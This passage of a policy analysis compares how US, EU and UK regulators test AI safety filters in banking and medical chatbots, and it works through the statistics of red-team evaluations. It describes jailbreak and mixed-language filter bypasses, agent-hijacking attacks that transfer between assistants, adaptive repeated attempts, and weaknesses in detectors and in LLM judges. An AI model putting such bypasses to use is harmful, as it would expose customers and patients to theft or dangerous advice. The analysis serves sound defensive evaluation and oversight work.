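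This reply shows that the agencies have considered attackers, and it is fairly strong in the FDA's case. A reviewer who wanted an adaptive test of Case B's filter could cite the draft's language on evasion and penetration testing. But a maker could follow that language without learning much about the filter. Fuzz testing sends malformed input to see whether software crashes or misbehaves, whereas a jailbreak is usually a well-formed message. Penetration testers often concentrate on servers, logins and data connections, and could finish their work without trying to jailbreak the assistant.

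Stress tests have a different limitation. A fixed set of extreme cases covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and an attacker who fails with one attack can try another.

Zhou (2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*) finds a similar problem in guidance from the FDA and other bodies, which describes what companies must demonstrate but not how to test for it. Zhou's category of adversarial risk includes curious users and harmless questions that resemble attacks, so it would cover the mother in Case B who rewords a blocked question.

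Both systems allow a test in which someone searches for the worst case, and the FDA's draft points towards one, so it is too strong to say that they test only for expected conditions. However, a company can satisfy either system's guidance with results from a sample, and that is usually what the regulator sees.

### Six gaps

#### The filter is often not what the regulator reviews

The FDA reviews devices and bank validators review models, but a safety filter may be only one part of a device and may not count as a model.

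This gap is narrower at the FDA. The draft calls for a description of each model in the device, including any processing of its outputs and any quality-control algorithm that checks its inputs, even a third party's. Case B's filter fits that description. But describing a filter takes much less work than attacking it, and the main performance study would still measure whether the assistant gives parents sound advice. A bank might list the filter in its model inventory, on a separate list of AI tools, or nowhere. Zhou's framework avoids the problem by treating the filter as a layer with its own tests, separate from the language model and the surrounding application.

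#### Generative AI can fall out of scope

A bank can move a filter out of SR 26-2's scope by replacing a classifier with a language model, and a health company can avoid FDA review of a whole product by claiming only a wellness purpose.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the bank agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because they think governance is unnecessary. That is plausible, and the OCC's November framework supports it, but that framework guides only OCC examiners. The three agencies have also promised an information request, which would not close the gap by itself because such a request imposes no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out.

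#### Nobody states how hard to attack, or what counts as a pass

SR 26-2 sets no minimum attack effort and no pass mark, and each bank sets its own performance thresholds. The validation and cybersecurity sections of the FDA's draft come closer, since a maker should set success criteria in advance and justify them clinically. But the maker chooses the criteria, and the draft sets no minimum number of hours or attempts for the penetration testing it requests. The OCC's framework states that it does not set an enforceable standard. The Treasury-backed framework has a matrix of 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, but banks can choose whether to use it.

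The lack of a single pass mark is defensible. Successful attacks are more tolerable on an assistant that explains fees than on one that discusses children's medicines, and the FDA normally sets performance requirements by type of device. Leaving the testing effort unstated is harder to defend, because it makes results impossible to compare. Two makers could both report that penetration testing found no way past the filter, even if one had an engineer try for four hours and the other hired five specialists for three weeks, or about 600 hours in total. If neither has to disclose the effort, readers can't tell which filter was tested more thoroughly.

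The FDA suggests that makers can support their criteria with published literature. That works for a blood test with decades of studies behind it, but published attack success rates for AI safety filters range from almost zero to more than half, depending on the filter, the attacker and the definition of success.

#### Wrongful blocks and missed attacks end up in separate reports

Neither SR 26-2 nor the security part of the FDA's draft calls for reporting the rate at which a filter misses attacks alongside the rate at which it turns away honest customers. A security team reports the first, and a product team reports the second.

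Suppose Case B, with 100,000 conversations a month, can run its filter at two settings. The looser one wrongly blocks 500 conversations and lets through 50 dangerous answers. The stricter one wrongly blocks 5,000 and lets through 20, so it prevents 30 more dangerous answers but turns away another 4,500 people. If one in 500 of those people has an emergency and delays seeking care because of the refusal, nine patients come to harm. The stricter setting looks better in a security report because the report counts dangerous answers but not wrongly blocked conversations. That setting might still be right, but the report doesn't contain enough information to tell.

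The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would count excessive refusal as a failure, which should help if it becomes policy. Banks may have an incentive to block too much, because SR 26-2 defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, and a customer who gives up on the assistant after a wrongful block may cost the bank very little.

#### The vendor can change the model silently

In its draft, the FDA asks makers to compare the version they tested with the version they release, and SR 26-2 links the frequency of validation to the frequency and scope of changes. Both depend on the company knowing that something has changed. Zhou points out that an outside provider's update can alter an assistant's behaviour without visibly changing the code of the product that contains it. The OCC framework's adjustments for continuously updated models, which Morrison Foerster summarises, would also work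 only if the bank noticed the update.

A vendor may also have little to lose from a bad update. American Banker reports that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, while courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the system. If Case A's bank pays $3,000 a month for its cloud filter, it could recover at most $36,000 under such a cap.

#### There is no shared channel for reporting filter failures

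Device makers report certain failures to the FDA, which publishes many of the reports. Banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape notes. These channels serve different purposes, and neither is meant to warn other users of the same filter.

SR 26-2 tells banks to consider the aggregate risk that arises when several models within one bank share data, assumptions or methods. But if 50 banks and 20 health companies rent the same filter, a single trick might work against all of them, and no regulator in either system is responsible for adding up that exposure. Banks can share warnings through an industry group, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but a health company that uses the same filter would not normally belong to it.

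### One failure in both systems

Suppose Case A's bank and Case B's maker rent the same filter from the same vendor. The filter passes both companies' tests, and both assistants launch on 1 March. On 1 June, someone discovers that a request written half in English and half in another language gets past the filter, and posts the method on a public forum.

Neither company has changed its product, so nothing prompts a new FDA submission or a new validation at the bank. The launch tests were accurate when the companies ran them, and both files still show a pass.

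#### Case B, as an authorised device

On 10 June, a father who has seen the forum post uses the trick to ask about his daughter's medicine. The assistant names a toxic dose, and she is hospitalized. If a doctor asks where the dose came from and contacts the maker, the maker might know by 15 June. It then has 30 calendar days to report a serious injury, so the FDA should learn of the failure by 15 July, about six weeks after the trick appeared. When the maker corrects the filter to reduce a risk to health, it usually has to report the correction within 10 working days of starting it.

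If the doctor doesn't ask, the maker may never connect the injury with its product. The FDA would then learn of the injury only if the father complained.

The maker might also find the problem in its logs before anyone gets hurt. It would still have to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, and naming a toxic dose for a child seems to qualify. But a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A maker whose specification covered only questions in English might argue that the filter worked as designed. That would be a poor argument, because nobody intends the assistant to name toxic doses in any language, but the maker is the one who first decides whether to report.

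#### Case A, in a national bank

At the bank, thieves with stolen logins use the trick to set up payments. The bank caps these payments at $300 but does not restrict where they go. In June, the thieves take $300 from each of 200 customers, $60,000 in all.

The customers notice first, some within days. The bank's fraud team refunds them and records 200 stolen logins, which is accurate but doesn't mention the filter. The team that runs the assistant sees nothing unusual. If the filter normally stops 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate conversations, it blocks about 29,400 conversations a month. In June it blocks about 29,200, which is within normal random variation. The bank learns the real cause only when somebody reads the transcripts of the disputed payments, perhaps in July.

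Even then, the bank probably does not have to tell its regulator. The 36-hour rule covers incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's services or business, and $60,000 is trivial for a bank with $80 billion in assets. The OCC would most likely find out at the next examination that covers the assistant, which could be many months later, and only if the examiner asked about successful attacks or the bank volunteered it.

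The examiner's options would then be limited. On 27 August 2026, the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that a bank's management has to address. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the new standards shift examiners' focus from process and documentation towards material financial risks. The missing attack test is a concern about process and the loss is small, so a formal finding would be hard to justify until the losses grew. The examiner could still press the bank informally or look for a breach of a specific law.

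Some supervisors would have even less basis for acting on an attack that only embarrassed the bank. The Federal Reserve stopped including reputational risk in its bank examinations in June 2025, according to a notice on its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

#### What the vendor knows

The bank and the device maker might each report the trick to the vendor, which could then fix the filter for everyone in an automatic update. If the bank reported first, Case B's patients could be safer without the device maker knowing that anything had been wrong. If the device maker reported first, the vendor might know in June why the bank was losing money, but it could withhold this from the bank unless their contract required a warning.

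## Which regulators already require firms to attack their own systems?

Regulators in the European Union can order a large bank to hire people to attack its live systems, and the Bank of England has run similar tests since 2014. In the United States, New York's financial regulator requires the companies it licenses to carry out penetration tests at least once a year, though the rule probably doesn't cover Case A's bank because it has a national charter. Nobody wrote these rules for safety filters, but they settle many practical questions that a filter test would raise, such as who attacks, for how long, what they may touch and who sees the results.

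### Who has to take a threat-led test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems while a regulator supervises. Article 26, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires a test at least every three years, though a regulator can ask for more or fewer. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions.

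*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover banks that matter to the whole financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the last two years, clearing houses, and the largest exchanges and insurers. The authority can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test, since an attack on live systems may crash them or expose data.

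The largest euro-area banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, must use outside testers every time. Other firms may use their own staff, but FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, notes that they must use outside testers for every third test.

The British scheme is called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm takes a test when its regulator requests one, either as part of routine supervision or after an incident. A firm can also ask to take one.

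### One test, from notification to attestation

If Case A's bank were in the euro area and the ECB had selected it for testing, the test would follow TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for this kind of exercise. DORA sets out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how to run it. A bank that completes a TIBER-EU test should therefore also comply with DORA, according to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

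The ECB first sends the bank a letter. The bank then appoints a small control team to manage the test and has three months to submit a project plan and a code name. Almost nobody else at the bank knows about the test, not even the security staff who will have to defend against it.

Within six months of the letter, the control team submits a scope document that the bank's board has approved. It lists the critical functions to test and the "flags", the targets the attackers will try to reach. Payments would be an obvious choice, and one flag might be a payment from a test customer's account to a stranger. The assistant would be in scope only if the bank or the authority recognised that it supports payments. If it only answered questions about fees, it would probably be left out.

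An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what those attackers could learn about it. The firm proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. One of these may be based on a threat that nobody has yet seen in practice. An attack on the assistant would fit well here, because the firm may not find a criminal group that already steals from banks by jailbreaking their chatbots.

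The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report every week, and the control team can suspend the test if it threatens real damage. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or inside information, so that they can still test the systems behind a strong outer defence. In Case A, the control team might show the testers the filter's verdicts or switch off the input check to see whether the output and action checks hold.

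After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers deliver their report within four weeks. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own account and both sides replay the attack together. Comparing the two accounts would be particularly useful in testing a filter, because it would show whether the defenders can tell a jailbreak from a stolen login.

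Once the authority accepts both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan has to give the root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of not fixing it. The bank's usual supervisors assess the plan.

Finally, the ECB issues an attestation, which certifies only that the bank conducted the test properly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) allows it to withhold the attestation if, for example, someone tells the defenders about the test. A bank can therefore receive an attestation even if the attackers captured every flag, and might be refused one despite excellent defences if its control team was careless. This gives banks less reason to choose an easy test, but outsiders cannot judge from an attestation how secure a bank is.

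A bank that used all the time allowed would need about 14 months, plus the time the authority took to give its approvals. SureCloud's *DORA threat led penetration testing* estimates around six months and a cost of £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. SureCloud is a vendor, and its figures are only a rough guide. A £200,000 test every three years would cost Case A less than a third of a penny for each of the 72 million conversations it would handle in that time. For a small company with Case B's 100,000 conversations a month, the same test would cost about 5.6 pence per conversation.

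### What the tests have found

Banks keep their individual reports secret, but British regulators publish a yearly summary. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which attackers successfully used 469 tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had left systems unpatched, staff had stored passwords in spreadsheets, and some help desks barely checked callers' identities.

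These results show that hired attackers regularly find problems at firms that regulators already supervise closely. They do not show how secure the firms are, because the summary counts only the tactics that succeeded. Thirty-six successes would be much more alarming out of 40 attempts than out of 4,000. A filter report that listed only successful jailbreaks would have the same limitation.

It is also unclear how much the tests improve security. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, more than a decade after CBEST began. The firms tested differ from year to year, so those tested earlier may still have improved. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and would combine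 them with automated testing and continuous monitoring.

Some evidence suggests that banks respond when supervisors test them. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that the number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by 41.2% in connection with an ECB cyber stress test. That exercise tested how banks would cope with a successful attack and involved no hired attackers, so it is only indirect evidence for penetration tests. The article's explanation, which would apply to both kinds of test, is that each bank underinvests in security because some of the benefit goes to other banks, and that a supervisor's attention gives banks more reason to invest.

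### The FDA's security duties for connected devices

Under section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of an internet-connected device must show the FDA that it has dealt with cybersecurity before the device goes on sale. The maker needs a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after launch, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components. It must also supply patches, and do so as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA can put an application on hold if this information is missing, according to *FDA cybersecurity guidance* by the security vendor Blue Goat Cyber.

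The FDA recommends that medical device makers attack their own systems, but the law does not specifically require it. The recommendation comes from non-binding guidance, most recently *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). A maker could use another method but would have to convince the FDA that it gave the same assurance.

The guidance recommends that makers build a threat model covering the whole system, including its supply chain and updates, and state their assumptions. One of the FDA's examples is to assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can change messages on it. The equivalent for Case B's filter would be to assume that the user sees every refusal and can reword the question as often as they like.

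The FDA also wants makers to assess security risk separately from ordinary safety risk, because they cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data. Makers instead assess exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a weakness. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a toxic dose out of Case B. A safety engineer might rate this failure as rare, but a security engineer would ask how hard the wording is to find and whether other people could copy it. If a tester found it in an afternoon and it works every time, the weakness is serious.

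This approach suits filters better than the FDA's validation of performance on representative patients. It could even cover the mother who rewords her question about acetaminophen, because security failures can be unintentional under the guidance. But this would apply only if the maker regarded a harmful answer as a security failure.

The guidance recommends that a penetration test report describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. This would partly solve the problem of comparing four hours of testing with 600, because the FDA would know which a maker had done, but the guidance doesn't set a minimum.

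Like the FDA's other device rules, section 524B does nothing for the version of Case B sold as a wellness product.

### Rules that name attacks on AI

#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 comes closer to covering safety filters than any of the rules above. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned training data, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and other attacks specific to AI.

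A jailbreak fits that description, but the Article is about resisting "unauthorised third parties", and Case A's customers are authorised to use the assistant. A regulator could argue that a customer isn't authorised to make it reveal someone else's balance. An outsider who plants instructions in an invoice is much more clearly an unauthorised third party.

The Article doesn't specify an attack test or a maximum attack success rate. Makers would almost certainly have to try some manipulated inputs to show that their systems resist them, but they could use a fixed list of prompts.

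The Act applies these duties to only some financial and medical systems. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties' start dates, which had been August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
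| Emergency patient triage | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical software that needs an outside body's approval | Yes, as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| A bank's customer assistant, such as Case A | Probably not | None |

If Case A's bank operated in the EU, the Act would require its credit-scoring model, but not the chatbot that moves money, to resist manipulated inputs. Case B is more likely to qualify as high-risk, because European rules require outside approval for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. However, in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its high-risk requirements, including Article 15, would no longer apply directly.

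Makers also need technical standards that define "appropriate" robustness in terms they can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, which was a main reason the duties were postponed. They then aimed to finish the main standards by late 2026. A maker that follows a standard can presume it complies with the law only after the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a maker and an assessor can reasonably disagree about how much testing is enough.

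Article 55 of the Act does explicitly require adversarial testing. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to look for large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Case A's bank might rent a model that has been through this testing. The bank would learn little from the results about whether its own assistant gives bad investment advice, and nothing about the filter it added afterwards.

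#### Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out of SR 26-2. The authority would expect financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, test it before use and monitor it afterwards, with more care for riskier uses. Ignoring such guidelines would not break the law, but the authority could consider this when judging how well an institution manages risk.

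Since May 2024, SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has applied to British banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" would probably count. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying model controls to important rule-based systems that fall outside the definition. SS1/23 could therefore cover all three layers of Case A's filter, whereas SR 26-2 would probably cover only the trained classifier.

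A rule with wider coverage does not necessarily require a harder test. SS1/23 expects independent validators to examine how a model performs under a range of conditions, much as SR 11-7 did, but it does not prescribe an adaptive attack. Neither SS1/23 nor the Singapore proposal sets a minimum number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate. A British supervisor could more easily ask why nobody had validated a filter, but would still have to decide whether testing it with 500 fixed prompts was adequate.

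### Patching a hole and lowering a rate

Suppose a threat-led test of Case A finds two ways to steal money. One uses a server that lacks a security update, and the other uses a request written half in English and half in another language.

The bank installs the update and asks the testers to try again. The same exploit no longer works on that server and will keep failing unless somebody undoes the change, so the bank can close that finding.

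The bank then retrains the filter on mixed-language requests. The filter now blocks the original message and most close variants, but one in 200 variants still gets through. Retraining again cuts that to one in 1,000. The filter has improved, but the bank cannot say that it has closed the hole, because nobody can list all the wordings that might work. The retrained filter may also block more bilingual customers with honest questions, a side effect that server updates seldom have.

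A remediation plan that addresses findings one by one suits a server better than an AI safety filter. For the filter, a bank would also need to report how often attacks succeeded before and after the change, which a threat-led test isn't designed to measure. Its testers try to reach a few targets, called flags, by any route that works, and they have little reason to repeat a method that has already succeeded.

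A three-year testing cycle is also too slow for filters. If a vendor updates the filter every month, a bank will have used 36 versions between tests. The bank also cannot assume that its testers know how to attack a language model. The European Commission requires an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each, but that experience is in penetration testing and red teaming generally.

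The difference between a server and a filter is easy to exaggerate, though. Threat-led tests also target employees, and training makes employees less likely to click on a fraudulent link but doesn't remove the risk. Banks manage that risk partly by assuming that somebody will eventually click and limiting what the attacker can then reach. CBEST tests often start with the attacker already inside the network.

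The same approach would work well for Case A. The control team could give the testers a leg-up, in this case an assistant with its filter switched off, and see whether they can exceed the $300 payment limit or read another customer's records. If they can't, the bank can tolerate a less reliable filter. This test would also stay valid through most filter updates because it doesn't depend on the filter.

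Case B has far fewer safeguards behind its filter. If the assistant tells a parent a toxic dose, no safeguard like a payment limit or fraud team stands between that answer and the child. The maker could add one by having a fixed protocol supply all dosing information, as UpDoc's design does for medical decisions. Without one, the product's safety depends directly on how often the filter fails, which a penetration test doesn't measure.

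## How much can a robustness test prove?

A bank or device maker can estimate how often its filter fails by attacking it many times and counting the attacks that get through. If it draws the attacks at random from a fixed collection, it can use the count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for that collection. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal. Against that kind of attacker, a test can show only whether a given amount of effort was enough to beat the filter.

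### The rule of three

Suppose a filter fails on a fraction p of attack attempts, and each result is independent of the others. The filter stops one attempt with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A weak filter can look perfect in a short test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a system fails once in every 1,000 attempts, a test using the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public collection of attack prompts, will show no failures 73.1% of the time. It takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

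In practice, the tester knows the result and wants to find p. One way is to find the largest p that would still give a clean result at least a 5% chance of happening, which is the conventional cutoff. This value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n attempts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

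The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound.

| Attempts with no failures | Chance of this result if the filter fails 1 time in 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in Case A's 10,000 monthly attempts |
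|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.95% | 295 |
| 313 | 73.1% | 0.95% | 95 |
| 520 | 59.4% | 0.57% | 57 |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | almost zero | 0.01% | 1 |

The bounds in the table come from the exact method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also works when some attacks succeed. The upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of a result this good or better. One failure in 3,000 attempts gives a bound of about 0.16%, and five failures give about 0.35%. A tester who also wants a lower bound has to split the 5% between the two, which raises the upper bound. For 520 attempts with no failures, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 0.71%, so a report needs to state whether it calculated one bound or both.

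Kaur argues that critics go too far when they call such tests nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports this. 299 attempts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A test of that size can expose a bad filter, but it can't show that a filter's failure rate is far below 1%.

#### When 3,000 attempts count as fewer

Test collections seldom contain 3,000 independent attacks. Their makers often write many variants of one template, and a filter that stops one variant will probably stop the others. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 attempts count as about 880 and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly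 0.34%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the formal bound.

A failure rate also depends on whether the test counts prompts or responses. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early model, it reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful one.

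#### Comparing two versions

Showing that a filter has improved takes more prompts than setting an upper bound on its failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version of the filter. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is 22.6%.

This matters for Case B's change control plan, which allows a retrained filter only if attacks succeed no more often than before. A test with a few hundred prompts would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, so the filter could pass every month while getting steadily worse.

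### What a 0.1% bound means in Case A

If Case A's bank runs 3,000 independent attempts and sees no failures, it can claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. With 10,000 attempts a month, up to 10 attacks could still succeed. If each one sent $300 to a stranger, the bank would lose up to $3,000 a month, which it could easily absorb. But 10 a month might be far too many if each one exposed another customer's records.

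The same bound is less reassuring if one attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. If the bank locked an account after five blocked messages, a single customer couldn't make that many attempts, but thieves with 200 stolen logins could.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

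In Case A, a 1% wrongful block rate stops 19,900 honest conversations a month. If the filter also catches 90% of attacks, or 9,000 a month, only about 31% of its 28,900 blocks are correct. Bank staff would need about 480 hours a month to spend one minute reviewing each block.

The share of correct blocks depends heavily on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which the defence has the same two error rates in both cases, but 47.6% of its interventions are correct when 1% of interactions are attacks and only 8.3% are correct when 0.1% are attacks. A bank rarely knows its true attack rate, so the paper sensibly recommends reporting results for a range of plausible rates.

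It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Suppose 100,000 of Case A's conversations involve a payment, and 4,000 of these are attacks. A filter with the same error rates would block 3,600 attacks and 960 legitimate conversations, so 79% of its blocks would be correct.

Common summary scores can hide how often a detector raises false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.879 on AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When attacks made up 2% of traffic, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harder ones, so its false alarm rate depended on which harmless cases the testers included.

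In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on data like its training data. The detector blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the average bank customer would set off fewer.

Wrongful blocks are at least easy to measure, because a random sample of conversations is enough. If the bank reads 3,000 legitimate conversations and finds 30 wrongful blocks, the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.4%, or roughly 14,000 to 28,000 wrongly blocked conversations a month.

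### Why the formula fails against an adaptive attacker

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. An adaptive attacker violates both assumptions. Each refusal gives the attacker a hint, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. Once an attempt succeeds, repeating it is almost certain to work.

The failure rate in a test also describes only the prompts in that test. Suppose the bank's 3,000 prompts are all in English, and the filter stops every one. The 0.1% bound is correct for English prompts of that kind, but mixed-language requests may still get past the filter every time. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures with another set, unless the tester has a reason to think the two are alike.

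Kaur compared two well-known attack collections with 9,089 ordinary user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, the attack prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the ordinary queries. Attack prompts should look different from ordinary queries, so a comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

Government testers have measured how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to the target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests run with the UK AI Security Institute on an assistant that used a late-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks on some of the assistant's tasks and tried them on tasks they had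 held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in other simulated settings, including a bank, so an attacker might be able to develop an attack on one company's assistant and use it against another's.

#### Repeated attempts

CAISI also ran five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% within 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. They didn't because the attacks nearly always worked on some tasks and seldom worked on others.

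The same average failure rate can mean very different risks, depending on how an attacker chooses requests. Suppose a filter faces ten kinds of forbidden request. One kind gets through 1% of the time and the other nine never do, so the average is 0.1%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and tries it 1,000 times has a 10% chance of success. If the attacker spreads the 1,000 attempts evenly over all ten kinds, the chance is 63%. An attacker who already knows the weak kind and uses all 1,000 attempts on it is almost certain to succeed.

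In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to account for this. They try each harmful request repeatedly, estimate how success rates vary between requests, and use that variation to predict what happens with more attempts. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

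They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A bank that ranked threats by first-attempt success would have prioritized the attack that was less successful after fifteen attempts. The method assumes that the attacker makes the same kind of attempt each time, so it suits a thief who runs a script that scrambles spellings, but not one who reads the replies and adapts.

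### Reporting effort instead of a rate

A tester can report whether an adaptive attacker succeeded within a stated amount of effort. In Case A, the report might say that three pairs of testers, each with two years' experience of attacking language models, spent 200 hours per pair and sent up to 20,000 messages. They saw only the assistant's replies. None obtained an unauthorised payment, but one pair extracted another customer's balance after 140 hours.

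A test result that records how many messages an attack took, and the testers' skill and access, is more useful than a percentage because the bank can compare it with its threat model. From the number of messages, the bank can tell whether locking accounts would have stopped the attack. From the testers' skill and access, it can tell whether a thief with a stolen login could carry out the attack. If testers fail even when they can read the filter's internal scores, that is stronger evidence of robustness than if they had seen only refusals.

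Regulators also have to weigh the effort an attack takes against what the attacker could gain. At $100 an hour, a trick that takes 200 hours to find costs $20,000. Nobody would spend that to steal $300 once, but thieves who could use the trick on 200 customers would take $60,000, so 200 hours of resistance would not deter them. The number of hours also becomes less informative as attack software improves, because a program can send more messages in an afternoon than a person could write in months.

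#### How many trials is one expert?

A tester who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the statistics. A second trial needs a different tester, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over from the first.

If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26%. If only three are run and all fail, it is 63%. A bound of 0.1% would require roughly 3,000 expert campaigns, which few companies could pay for.

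A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a filter is good if the testers have shown they can beat a weak one. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the same testers attack a system known to be weak. Case A's bank could use an old version of its filter, or the current one with a layer switched off. If the testers beat weak filters 90% of the time and good ones 10% of the time, they are nine times as likely to fail against a good filter as against a weak one, so one failed campaign makes the odds that the filter is good nine times higher. In Kaur's example, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

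If the same testers also beat 85% of good filters, a failed campaign raises the odds that a filter is good by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test can tell good filters from bad ones. The bank would have to estimate how often the testers beat good filters, because nobody has a filter known to be good on which to measure this.

### When a language model marks the test

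Testers have to decide whether each attack succeeded. With thousands of answers to read, they usually give the job to another language model, which makes its own mistakes.

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose Case A's bank makes 3,000 attempts and three succeed, a true rate of 0.1%. Its judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. It will flag about 33 answers, about 30 of them harmless, so the measured rate will be 1.1%.

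Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that medical statisticians use for imperfect diagnostic tests. For attacks, it works out as:

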